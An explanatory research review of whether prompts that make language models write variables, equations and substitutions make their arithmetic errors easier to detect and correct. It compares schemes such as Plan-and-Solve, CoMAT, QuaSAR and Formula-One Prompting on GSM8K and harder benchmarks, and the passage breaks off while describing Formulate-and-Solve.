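# Do symbolic formalisation steps in prompts make language models' arithmetic errors easier to detect and correct?

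## What is a formalised prompt, and which errors could it expose?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A user gives it some text, called a prompt, and the model continues it. The wording of the prompt affects the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, with every intermediate step written out, before each new question. The models then wrote intermediate steps of their own, and the largest models more than doubled their scores on one set of school mathematics problems. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. Many newer models write one without any examples because they were trained to.

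That set of problems was GSM8K, the standard collection of arithmetic word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Each problem describes an everyday situation and has a number as its answer. People wrote the roughly 8,500 problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

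Leading models have largely solved GSM8K too. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached 97.1% with GPT-4 in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported that the best models of January 2025 scored about 95% and that some developers had stopped reporting the score. Part of the shortfall came from flaws in the test. GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned edition, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 test problems, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026). But Vendrow and colleagues also found that some of the errors attributed to label noise were real mistakes by the models.

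High-scoring models leave few errors to study. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave DeepSeek-Chat 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and it got 94% right, leaving 30 wrong solutions. Researchers therefore tend to use older or smaller models, or insert errors themselves.

A formalised prompt asks for a chain of thought in which the model names the quantities in the problem as variables, writes an equation that connects them, and shows each number going into the equation before it gives an answer. Few published prompts require all of this. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is typical in requiring only part of it, with instructions that include "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals". Most research on such prompts tests whether scores go up, which is a separate question from whether the remaining errors become easier to find and whether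 anyone then fixes them. A prompt could prevent half of a model's errors without making the rest any easier to detect.

### One problem, two layouts

A baker makes 17 trays of 24 rolls, keeps 35 rolls and sells the rest at 3 dollars each. How much money does the baker take in?

A plain chain of thought, with no prescribed layout, might read: "The baker makes 17 × 24 = 408 rolls. After keeping 35, the baker has 373 to sell. At 3 dollars each, that makes 1,119 dollars."

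A formalised solution to the same problem looks like this:

- Variables: t = 17 trays, r = 24 rolls per tray, k = 35 rolls kept, p = 3 dollars per roll
- Equation: revenue = (t·r − k)·p
- Substitution: (17·24 − 35)·3
- Calculation: 17·24 = 408, then 408 − 35 = 373, then 373·3 = 1119

Both layouts use the same arithmetic, but the second also records which quantity each number stands for and states how the quantities relate before substituting any numbers. The problem can be solved without either addition, and Cobbe and colleagues remark that the vast majority of GSM8K problems can be solved without defining a variable. The argument for the extra lines is that each number now appears at least twice, so a reader or a program can spot a mismatch between two copies.

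### Four planted errors

Suppose the solution contains exactly one mistake. The table shows four possibilities, each of which spoils the final answer.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Answer | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 17·24 = 398 | 1089 | the line with a calculator |
| Substitution | 53 goes in for k | 1065 | the line with the variable list |
| Formalisation | the equation is t·r·p − k | 1189 | the equation with the problem text |
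| Missing step | k drops out, leaving t·r·p | 1224 | the equation with the variable list, and then with the problem text |

A calculation error is a wrong result from a correctly written expression. Formalising helps least with these errors, because "17 × 24 = 398" would also appear in a plain solution, where it would be just as easy to catch with a calculator.

A substitution error is a wrong value put in for a variable in an otherwise correct equation. The formalised layout should make this easier to spot, because the list has k = 35 and a line just below it has 53. In the plain version, "after keeping 53" looks fine until somebody checks it against the problem. Wei and colleagues give a real example, in which a woman coaches 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at 30 dollars an hour. The model calculated her yearly coaching hours as 15 × 30, using the pay rate instead of the number of weeks. The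 layout doesn't help if the model makes the mistake while writing the list. If the list has k = 53, every later line agrees with it, and the mistake can only be found by checking the problem text.

In a missing-step error, the solution leaves out a quantity or operation that it needs. If the model lists a variable k but doesn't use it in the equation, a reader who checks each variable will notice. The unused variable may be a sign of an error, but it doesn't prove one, because some word problems include numbers that are irrelevant to the answer. If the model never listed k, the reader will see no sign of the omission in the written solution.

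The remaining type is the formalisation error, an equation that does not match the situation in the problem. The equation t·r·p − k takes the 35 rolls off the revenue instead of off the stock. A careful reader could catch this from the units alone, since it subtracts rolls from dollars. But (t·r + k)·p, which adds the 35 rolls instead of removing them, has consistent units and gives 1329. Comparing lines of the solution will not reveal this error, and a calculator will confirm every step. To find it, someone has to reread the problem and check how the equation treats the 35 rolls.

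### How often each kind occurs

Researchers have sorted models' mistakes in several ways, and the counts differ considerably. Wei and colleagues sorted 50 wrong GSM8K solutions from LaMDA, a Google model, by how much editing each needed. Four needed only a calculator. Eight had sound wording but wrong numbers or symbols in the equations, as in the coaching example, and eleven lacked a single step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem. Wang and colleagues found a similar order for GPT-3 on 100 problems, with calculation errors in 7, missing steps in 12 and misunderstandings in 27. Zhong and colleagues also name misunderstanding as the main limit on GPT-3.5.

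On that evidence, the most common errors are the ones a formalised layout exposes least. But in a newer count, *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute about 75% of the errors of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, to miscalculations, incorrect substitutions and omitted terms within otherwise reasonable steps. If that figure held generally, a formalised layout could expose a much larger share of errors. The two counts are hard to reconcile because they use different models and error categories. For example, another researcher may well classify an omitted term as a misreading.

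Models make further kinds of error on harder problems. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough? (2023)* sorted GPT-4's mistakes on 100 difficult questions and found 34 failures to recall the right concept, 30 computation errors and 15 "grounding" errors, in which the model had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) has the closest published match to the distinction between formalisation and calculation. It separates a "modeling error" (wrong variables or equations) from a calculation error made in a correct setup.

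Experiments also support treating writing an expression and computing it as different skills. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two separately on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. In one task the model only had to write the correct expression for a problem, and in another it only had to compute an expression it was given. Without a chain of thought, the models were better at writing expressions than at computing them. Allowing a chain of thought raised accuracy on GSM8K computation by 58.7 percentage points, averaged over four models, and accuracy at writing expressions in symbols by only 6.7. Since a plain chain of thought already removes much of the trouble with calculation but does far less for writing the equation, a formalised prompt would have to help with the equation to be worth using.

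How often an error occurs doesn't show how easily a model can detect it. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted nine types of error, one per solution, in 1,800 solutions to GSM8K and similar problems. To make a calculation error, they changed the result of one step but kept its numbers and operators. When GPT-4 read the solutions, it recognised that they were wrong 94% of the time, averaged over four tasks. For calculation errors, which a calculator can detect instantly, the figure was 68%, the lowest of the nine types.

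### Two hypotheses

The hypothesis in favour of formalised prompts is that they split one long judgement into many local ones. To check the plain solution, a reader has to judge whether the whole paragraph correctly answers the problem. The formalised solution can be checked in twelve smaller steps: whether each of the four listed values matches the problem, whether the equation does, whether each of the four substituted numbers matches the list, and whether each of the three results is right. The last seven checks don't require understanding the word problem. Clear boundaries between steps may also help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs (2026)* argues that an ordinary chain of thought is a continuous stream that is hard to divide into steps afterwards.

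The rival hypothesis is that formalising only makes an error look orderly. In the solution that ends in 1189, the variable list is correct, the substitutions match it, and all three results are confirmed by calculator. Eleven of the twelve checks pass. This gives a reader, or a model reviewing its own work, more reason for confidence than the plain version does, so either might reasonably skim the one line that needed thought.

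### What counts as finding or fixing an error

Detection means judging that a solution contains an error, localisation means naming the first wrong step, and correction means producing a right answer after a wrong one.

None of the three guarantees the others. Four of the 50 LaMDA solutions needed only a calculator, and another 17 contained a calculation error together with some other fault. A calculator would therefore have flagged errors in 21 solutions but fully corrected only 4. A model can also correct an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. A right answer also doesn't prove that the solution is free of errors. Wei and colleagues describe a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third leave to swim and another third leave to eat. The model worked out that 12 had gone into the cave and gave 12 as the number left, which happens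 to be correct.

Two rates describe how well a checker detects errors. Recall is the share of wrong solutions that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct solutions that it does not flag. Either means little without the other, since a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Li and colleagues' 1,800 solutions all contained an error, so their detection figures measure recall but not how often a model would flag correct solutions.

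When most solutions are correct, a checker's specificity matters a great deal. Suppose 50 solutions in 1,000 are wrong, and a checker has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It will flag 40 wrong solutions and 95 correct ones, so most of its alarms will be false. Splitting a judgement into many small ones can make this worse. If a model carries out the twelve checks on a correct solution, and each independently has a 1% chance of a false objection, the solution will pass all of them only 89% of the time (0.99 to the twelfth power). A calculator avoids this problem because it raises no false objections to correct arithmetic.

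The choice of checker also matters. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. Models often miss their own errors. In Li's 2026 experiments, three older models recognised between 10% and 82% of their wrong solutions. An external check uses something other than the model that wrote the solution, such as a calculator or an algebra program.

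Many experiments also use an oracle, a source that supplies the truth. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (2026)* includes an oracle condition that shows the model exactly where its errors are before it tries again. Even in the baseline, the model is told that its previous answer was wrong, which an ordinary user could not tell it. A correction rate from such a set-up measures how well a model repairs an error once somebody else has found it.

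The two hypotheses can be tested by planting the same error in a plain and a formalised solution and giving both to the same checker. If local judgements help, recall should rise with no loss of specificity. It should rise most for substitution errors and missing steps, because the checker can compare the solution against the variable list. If the layout merely looks orderly, recall for formalisation errors should stay the same or fall. Both hypotheses could be true, in which case an average over all kinds of error would hide two opposite effects.

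## Which prompts ask for variables and equations, and what does each part contribute?

Researchers designed most formalised prompts to raise scores, so most of the evidence about them comes from comparing scores. The three main schemes, published between 2023 and 2025, range from one extra sentence to a four-part template. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still the best evidence of which parts of the layout have any effect.

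### What the prompts tell the model to do

Plan-and-Solve asks for the least formalisation of the three. Wang and colleagues replaced "Let's think step by step", the usual prompt for a chain of thought without worked examples, with an instruction to "devise a plan" and then carry it out. Their fuller version, PS+, also tells the model to extract the variables with their numerals and then "calculate intermediate variables (pay attention to correct numerical calculation and commonsense)". In one GPT-3 solution, the variable list gives Grace's weight as 125 pounds, and the last line adds Alex's 498 pounds to get 623. PS+ doesn't require an equation in variables, so the model can go straight from the list to the arithmetic.

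Leang, Gema and Cohen (2024), in *CoMAT*, require much more algebra. CoMAT stands for Chain of Mathematically Annotated Thought. Their example is a concert that sells all of its 50,000 tickets for 6,500,000 dollars in total. VIP tickets cost 250 dollars and regular tickets 100, and the question is how many VIP tickets the concert sold. The model has to complete four conversion steps before it solves anything:

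1. Name the quantities: v VIP tickets, r regular tickets, T tickets in total, prices P₁ and P₂, and revenue R.
2. Write the rules that connect them: v + r = T and P₁·v + P₂·r = R.
3. State the facts: T = 50,000, P₁ = 250, P₂ = 100 and R = 6,500,000.
4. Restate the question in symbols: find the v that satisfies both equations.

The model then replaces r with 50,000 − v, which gives 250v + 100(50,000 − v) = 6,500,000. This simplifies to 150v = 1,500,000, so v = 10,000. Because the rules and the facts are in separate steps, a reader can check the relationships without looking at any numbers.

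The closest published match to "list, write, explain, answer" is QuaSAR, short for Quasi-Symbolic Abstract Reasoning. Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, wanted the benefits of symbols without a complete translation into algebra, so their prompt lets the model mix symbols with ordinary language. It has four named steps:

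- Abstraction: pick out "the relevant predicates, variables, and constants" (a predicate here is a named relationship, such as the time fog takes to cover a distance).
- Formalisation: "translate the question in formal symbolic representation", referring back to the definitions in the first step.
- Explanation: solve the problem in numbered steps and "provide clear reasoning for each step".
- Answering: finish with "The answer is" and the result.

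In one sample problem, a fog bank covers 10 miles of a city every 75 minutes until the wind speed halves after an hour. The task is to find how long the fog takes to cover a quarter of the 72-mile city. In the QuaSAR solution, GPT-4o gives the speed after the change its own variable and splits the calculation into two phases. The fog covers 8 miles in the first 60 minutes and the remaining 10 miles at half speed in another 150, for a total of 210 minutes. A solver who never wrote down the second speed could easily forget about it.

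Besides specifying a layout, the QuaSAR prompt tells the model at the start of the third step to consider its formalisation in detail and "ensure this is correct". Any gain over a plain chain of thought could therefore come from this request for a check, from the symbols, or from both.

Related schemes include Formula Prompting, which has the model write the equations first, and MathPrompter, which calculates an answer more than once from the same variables.

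### How much the scores changed

All three groups tested their schemes on GSM8K against a plain chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Scheme | Model | Plain | With the scheme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS+ | GPT-3 | 56.4 | 59.3 | +2.9 |
| CoMAT | Qwen2-7B | 81.8 | 79.8 | −2.0 |
| CoMAT | Qwen2-72B | 82.8 | 83.9 | +1.1 |
| CoMAT | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5 | 90.4 | −0.1 |
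| CoMAT | GPT-4o | 94.5 | 93.7 | −0.8 |
| QuaSAR | Llama-3-1B | 59.3 | 58.1 | −1.2 |
| QuaSAR | Qwen2-1.5B | 64.7 | 64.2 | −0.5 |
| QuaSAR | Llama-3-8B | 80.4 | 77.2 | −3.2 |
| QuaSAR | Qwen2-7B | 82.8 | 81.7 | −1.1 |
| QuaSAR | Llama-3-70B | 86.1 | 88.2 | +2.1 |
| QuaSAR | Qwen2-72B | 85.7 | 86.2 | +0.5 |
| QuaSAR | GPT-4o | 94.5 | 96.5 | +2.0 |

The score fell in seven of the twelve comparisons. With 1,319 test problems, many of these changes are small enough to be chance, but there is some pattern by model size. QuaSAR helped all three large models and none of the four small ones. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that small models fail to follow the layout. Fine-tuning (further training) seems to fix that. When they fine-tuned the four small models on solutions GPT-4o had written in the QuaSAR layout, all four beat copies fine-tuned on plain solutions, by 0.4 to 4.0 points on GSM8K.

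Of the two newer schemes, CoMAT lowered GPT-4o's score slightly and QuaSAR raised it by two points, although both papers used the same release of the model and reported the same baseline score. The prompts differ in too many ways to explain the difference in results.

Gains were larger on other benchmarks. PS+ raised GPT-3's average over six sets of arithmetic and algebra problems from 70.4% to 76.7%, close to the 77.6% it reached with hand-written worked examples. CoMAT raised the average of its four models on English olympiad problems from 23.7% to 30.7%. More than half of that increase came from Qwen2-7B, which often failed to produce any reasoning on these problems with the plain prompt. GPT-4o again did slightly worse with CoMAT. QuaSAR raised Llama-3-70B's score on olympiad problems from 22.8% to 38.2%. So the layouts may well help more on hard problems than on the everyday arithmetic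 of GSM8K, where the models could already find the right steps without them.

Two details in Wang and colleagues' results suggest caution about small gains. They tried several wordings of PS+ on AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems, and three that differed only slightly scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. They report the 46.0% as their main result, so part of the gain comes from choosing the best wording after seeing the scores. They also had GPT-3 solve each GSM8K problem ten times and took the most common answer. This raised the plain prompt's score from 56.4% to 70.7%, about five times the gain from the layout.

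### Which errors became rarer

Only Wang and colleagues examined how the kinds of error changed across all three prompts, using a hand count of GPT-3's errors on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Kind of error | Plain | Plan only | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 46 | 43 | 39 |

Missing steps account for five of the seven errors that PS+ removed, and calculation errors for the other two. Misunderstandings, which include most of what this report calls formalisation errors, didn't fall. Wang and colleagues had predicted the effect on missing steps, reasoning that a model that overlooks a variable is likely to overlook the step that uses it. They also found that solutions containing variable definitions tended to have fewer missing steps and calculation errors. The fall in missing steps, from 12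 to 7 in 100 problems, could be chance. But the pattern is plausible, because listing the quantities helps the model use each one but doesn't show how they relate.

A much larger study, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer for 14 models on 20 datasets. For mathematics and formal logic, it separated planning, which includes turning a problem into equations, from execution, which means working the equations out. A chain of thought mainly helped with execution, as Cheng and colleagues also found, but a symbolic solver (a program that does algebra or logic) was better still. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

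### Taking parts away

To find out what each part of a prompt contributes, all three groups ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and measure the change.

Wang and colleagues tested a prompt without a planning step that told GPT-3 to extract the variables, assign their numerals and then solve the problem step by step. It scored 50.5% on GSM8K, almost six points below the plain chain-of-thought prompt. Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate variables raised the score to 54.8%, still below plain chain of thought. A prompt with a plan but no variable extraction scored 58.2%, and the full PS+ prompt scored 59.3%. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore came from planning, while listing variables hurt when it was the main instruction and helped a little once there was a plan.

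Ranaldi and colleagues removed QuaSAR's steps one by one with GPT-4o:

| Step removed | Change on GSM8K | Average change over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Formalisation | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Explanation | −3.9 | −3.4 |
| Answering | −1.3 | −2.5 |

Formalisation and explanation appear to matter about equally, and listing the variables about half as much, but the whole prompt gained only 2.0 points over a plain chain of thought on GSM8K. GPT-4o scores about 92.3% without the formalisation step and about 92.6% without the explanation step. Both scores are below the 94.5% it got with no layout, just as variable extraction without a plan left GPT-3 below its plain score.

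Removing abstraction and formalisation together lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.5 points, less than removing formalisation alone. One possible reason is that the third step tells the model to consider the formalisation from the second. If the model never wrote one, that instruction may itself cause errors, and the 4.2-point drop from removing formalisation would reflect a broken prompt as well as the value of writing equations. Removing the answering step, which only sets the format of the final line, still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average, so some of the differences may come from how easily the scoring method could extract the answer.

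CoMAT's ablation is weaker evidence for the value of defining variables than it first appears. Leang and colleagues tested all sixteen combinations of the four conversion steps. Leaving out the first step, which defines the variables, lowered the average score by 6.9 percentage points. This was the largest drop for any single step, and they call the step fundamental. The average covers two benchmarks, AQuA and multiple-choice questions from the GaoKao, the Chinese university entrance exam. The GaoKao percentages all fit a set of 49 questions, which would make each question worth about two percentage points. The drop would then come from only ten questions, six from the GaoKao and four from AQuA.

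Other combinations contradict the idea that the first step is essential. Prompts with only the second step (the rules) or only the third (the list of facts) each averaged 77.3%, against 77.5% for the full prompt. The prompt with none of the four steps averaged 73.8%, higher than the 70.5% for the prompt that lacked only the first. On AQuA alone, plain chain of thought scored higher than the full CoMAT prompt. These results suggest that one conversion step may work as well as all four, but the GaoKao set is too small to show which one.

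### Numbers, letters and words

A formalised solution contains numbers, letters that stand for them, and words that define the letters. Other researchers have varied these parts separately.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) edited the worked examples in a prompt and measured what share of GSM8K problems PaLM-62B, a Google model, then solved. It solved 27.4% with the unedited examples and 10.1% with examples that showed only the answers.

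| Change to the worked examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.4% |
| Greek letters in place of the numbers | 25.7% |
| Wrong equations | 24.4% |
| Words without equations | 21.5% |
| Solutions about different people and objects from those in the question | 16.6% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |

When prompts included equations without words, the model did no better than with no working at all. Words without equations kept about two-thirds of the benefit of using both. Matching the words to the question also mattered more than getting the equations right.

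Some of the failures show why. In one problem, the model had to count the legs of 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. After normal examples, it wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds two, and got 48. After equation-only examples, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17, a formalisation error that the missing sentence about legs would have prevented. Examples without equations led to other mistakes. In one problem, the model worked out that John had 12 physical therapy sessions and gave 12 as the answer instead of calculating the cost. In another, it multiplied 5 by 44 and got 216. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh picked these cases because the normal examples succeeded and both reduced versions failed, so they illustrate the mechanisms but don't show how common each one is.

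The Greek letters appeared only in the examples, and PaLM still had to answer questions about actual numbers. The small drop from 27.4% to 25.7% means that PaLM could learn the form of a solution from examples without numbers, but it doesn't show that PaLM could solve problems by doing algebra with letters.

Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing that. Working at Amazon, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer GSM8K problems with equations and no explanation, in one of three notations. Their example is a babysitter who earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes:

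| Notation | First equation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 12/60 = 0.2 | 67.9% |
| Bare letters | v0/v1 = v2 | 52.5% |
| Descriptive names | hourly_rate/minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute | 66.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered the original model's score from 83.2% to 77.0%, so 77.0% is the fairer baseline. Dropping the words lowered the score by about 9 points from there. Using bare letters instead of numbers lowered it by another 15, and using descriptive names recovered nearly all of those 15 points.

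Bare letters cause errors partly because the model has to keep track of their values, such as v1 being 60. When Chung and Toshniwal ignored the model's final answers and had a program solve its equations, the score for bare letters rose to 58.9%. That was still almost 9 points below the 67.6% that the program got from the numerical equations, so the letters also led the model to write worse equations. With descriptive names, the program scored lower than the model, at 60.5% against 66.4%, so the model must sometimes have given the right answer after writing equations that didn't produce it.

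These results come from training and may not carry over to prompting, but they suggest that formalised prompts should name variables in words. CoMAT's concert example compromises by using a variable list, which defines v once as "number of VIP tickets". The model then has to use v correctly through several lines of algebra.

Pure calculation depends much less on words. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, taught Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to add long numbers by spelling out every step of the column method in the prompt. It got 90.5% of additions with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5% for the best ordinary prompt. When they removed most of the natural language, leaving the symbols and a few keywords such as "Len" and "Max", accuracy fell by a small but clear amount. Replacing the keywords with the meaningless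 "VBZ" and "UXO" lowered it further, and the misleading keywords "Str" and "Min" lowered it a lot, so the model was still using what it knew about the words to interpret the symbols.

Asking for notation can also make a model worse at setting up problems. Zhou and colleagues gave Codex about 50 addition word problems with large numbers and had it mark each sum so that a second copy, given the detailed addition prompt, could work it out. Correct additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of solutions set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, which they attribute to the special markers in the text. The overall score still doubled because the arithmetic had been so poor. A model that already adds well would have gained less and might have scored lower overall.

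### Does explaining a substitution add anything to writing it?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding an explanation to an equation. A direct test would compare "k = 35" with "k = 35, because the baker keeps 35 rolls" and change nothing else. QuaSAR's ablation comes closest, but the explanation step it removes also tells the model to solve the problem. The 3.4-point drop therefore includes any loss from no longer telling the model to work step by step.

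The indirect evidence suggests that explanations help more with choosing an equation than with filling it in. In the problem about legs, a sentence supplied facts that the equation needed but the question did not state. Descriptive names explain every quantity in an equation, but the Llama model did only as well with them as with bare numbers, and better than with meaningless letters.

For calculation steps, showing the operation may matter more than describing it. When Zhou and colleagues left out the equation showing where each carried digit comes from, accuracy dropped. Their explanation is that a few examples fit many rules. Without an explicit equation, a model shown that 2 + 6 carries 0 and 8 + 7 carries 1 could infer that only the second pair of digits ever produces a carry.

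A sentence of explanation could still help whoever checks the solution, even if writing it doesn't help the model, but a final score can't measure that benefit. For example, a reader who sees "Because the baker keeps 35 rolls" knows which part of the problem to look at.

### What the scores leave out

Nearly all of these experiments measure only final answers. PS+ left 39 wrong answers, compared with 46 for the plain prompt, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining errors were easier to find. They may have been harder to find, because PS+ reduced only errors other than misunderstandings, so misunderstandings rose from 59% of wrong answers to 69%. A reader who relied on comparing lines or checking sums would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

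Ranaldi and colleagues ran one test of correction, in which they gave four models wrong solutions in plain or QuaSAR form and prompted the models to correct them. Each model worked on its own solutions and those of the other three, for a total of sixteen pairings. The correction rate was higher for QuaSAR solutions in thirteen pairings and equal in three. Llama-3-8B corrected 80% of its own QuaSAR solutions and 74% of its plain ones, while GPT-4o corrected 98% of its own in both forms.

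This is the most direct evidence in favour of the layout, but it has serious weaknesses. The experimenters included only wrong solutions, so the test couldn't measure how well a model detects errors or how often it would spoil a correct solution. The plain and QuaSAR solutions also contained different errors, and those in the QuaSAR set may have been easier to fix.

The correction rates look too high for natural errors. Llama-3-1B corrected 64% of its own wrong plain solutions, although it solves only 59% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and a model should do worse on problems it has already failed. The experimenters may have obtained the wrong solutions by asking for them. In the paper's plain solution to the fog problem, GPT-4o ignores the change in wind speed and writes that "we are instructed to provide the wrong final answer". If the other wrong solutions were produced this way,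 the models were correcting deliberate mistakes, which may be much easier to correct than real ones.

Leang and colleagues include a case in which a formalised layout led a model into an error and then exposed it, and the model detected the error but couldn't correct it. The problem was to find m, given that 18.5 dollars for m gallons is the same rate as 3.60 dollars for 7.5 gallons. With a plain chain of thought, the model correctly got 38.54. With CoMAT, it defined a variable a as "18.5 dol/m gal", which hid the unknown m inside a quantity that it then treated as known. A few lines later it derived 18.5 = 0.48. It wrote that this "indicates a misunderstanding in the setup", tried reading "m gal" as 1,000 gallons, and finally chose a wrong option.

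## What did a direct test of writing the equations first find?

In *Formula-One Prompting*, Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2026) asked newer models to write the equations before solving anything. They also sorted a sample of the failures by whether the equation was right, and had one model check its equations before using them.

The test used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. All five are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The 2,116 problems came from four benchmarks, all much harder than GSM8K.

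### What the prompts ask for

In Formula Prompting, the model receives a problem with instructions to "identify givens and target", write the key equations, solve the problem with them and verify the solution, all in one response. In the baker problem, the givens are the four numbers and the target is the revenue. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to explain the substitutions.

Formula-One Prompting, or F-1, also lets the model choose how to solve the equations. The model may reason step by step, write a Python program, calculate directly or eliminate options. If it writes a program, the researchers run it and take the output as the answer.

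The prompt wording varies between benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the largest, F-1 asks for the key variables, the target and then the main equations. The chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison there already asks the model to identify what is given and what it has to find, so the two prompts differ mainly in whether they ask for equations.

Nitarach and colleagues expected the prompts to work because models see so many equations in training. In one large collection of training text, they found that patterns typical of equations appeared 3.79 times as often as step-by-step phrases. But in a count in their appendix that used fewer patterns, step-by-step phrases were more common, so the argument depends heavily on which patterns are included.

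### How much accuracy improved

F-1 scored higher than chain of thought on all four benchmarks, averaged over the five models:

| Benchmark | Problems | Chain of thought | F-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench (olympiad mathematics) | 460 | 42.0 | 42.8 | +0.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics and physics) | 1,438 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +1.8 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 43.0 | 56.3 | +13.3 |
| AICrypto (cryptography proofs) | 18 | 80.3 | 87.5 | +7.2 |
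| Average of the four | | 55.30 | 61.06 | +5.76 |

The average counts each benchmark equally, so 18 cryptography proofs weigh as much as 1,438 olympiad problems. FinanceMath and AICrypto contain a tenth of the problems but account for about nine-tenths of the gain. When Nitarach and colleagues weighted the benchmarks by size, the gain shrank to 2.7 points.

The finance gain may come from answer formatting rather than from writing equations. On FinanceMath, F-1 came with a strict rule for the form of the last line, while the chain-of-thought prompt asked more loosely for a number with three decimals. In one example, the correct answer was 0.063. With the rival prompts, the model calculated the right return but gave it as a percentage, 6.3 or 6.252, and the scoring program marked it wrong. Three models improved by 16 to 26 points and the other two by less than 3, as one might expect if some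 models had trouble with the answer format. GPT-5 also chose to write code for 92% of the finance problems, so Python did much of its arithmetic.

Nitarach and colleagues also ran a paired comparison, testing both prompts on the same problems. Across 9,163 pairs from OlympiadBench and the short-answer part of IMO-Bench, the equation-first prompt scored 1.58 points higher. This figure is lower than 5.76 because it leaves out the finance and cryptography problems and counts every remaining problem equally. It is statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the pairs come from five models answering the same 1,838 problems, so they aren't fully independent. Scores rose by 2.32 points on OlympiadBench and fell by 1.05 points on the short-answer IMO problems, though that drop could easily be chance.

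The 1.58-point difference probably measures the equations and the choice of method together. Nitarach and colleagues present the paired comparison as isolating the equation step, with the model told to use a chain of thought in both conditions. But its net differences match those they report for the full F-1 prompt, which also lets the model choose its method. For example, GPT-5 has a net loss of 13 out of 400 short-answer IMO problems in both sets of results.

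For GPT-5 alone, they counted how many problems changed hands. Of 1,916 problems, GPT-5 solved 168 only with the equation-first prompt and 144 only with chain of thought. McNemar's test compares these two numbers and ignores every problem on which the prompts did equally well. If neither prompt were better, the 312 changes should split about evenly, and the test measures how far they depart from that:

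(168 − 144)² / (168 + 144) = 576 / 312 ≈ 1.85

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time, so GPT-5's net gain of 24 problems is weak evidence on its own.

The count of 312 changes also overstates the prompt's effect, because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's score on 100 problems varied by up to about six points between runs of the same prompt. Without a second run of the chain-of-thought prompt, we can't tell how many of the 144 "lost" problems were lost because of the equations.

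Nitarach and colleagues also argue that writing equations helps most where a problem has a standard formula, as in physics and finance. They cite GPT-5, which gained 2.55 points on OlympiadBench's physics calculations and 0.44 on its mathematics calculations. But those gains amount to only six physics problems and three mathematics problems. Across all five models, scores rose by an average of 2.0 points in mathematics and fell by an average of 0.7 in physics.

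A further experiment suggests that the choice of method adds little. Nitarach and colleagues gave three models extra room to reason and told them which method to use after writing the equations. Solving directly was best or tied for best in nine of twelve comparisons, ahead of adding a chain of thought or a program. Every prompt included equations, so the experiment can't show what they contributed. The extra reasoning clearly mattered, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 60% on FinanceMath when it solved directly or step by step, compared with 44% for F-1 in the main experiment and 28% for chain of thought.

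### A near-tie with an older equation-first method

Formulate-and-Solve came two years earlier. Kao, Wang and Hsieh (2024), in *Solving for X and Beyond*, designed it for word problems with several unknowns, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from nearly 90% with one or two unknowns to 20% with five. They found that a chain of thought usually led to the right equations, but the model then failed to solve them. Their method therefore divides the work:

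1. The model writes ten sets of about five worked examples, following general instructions on how people solve such problems.
2. The researchers try each set on 20 problems and keep the most accurate.
3. The model turns each new problem into a system of equations.
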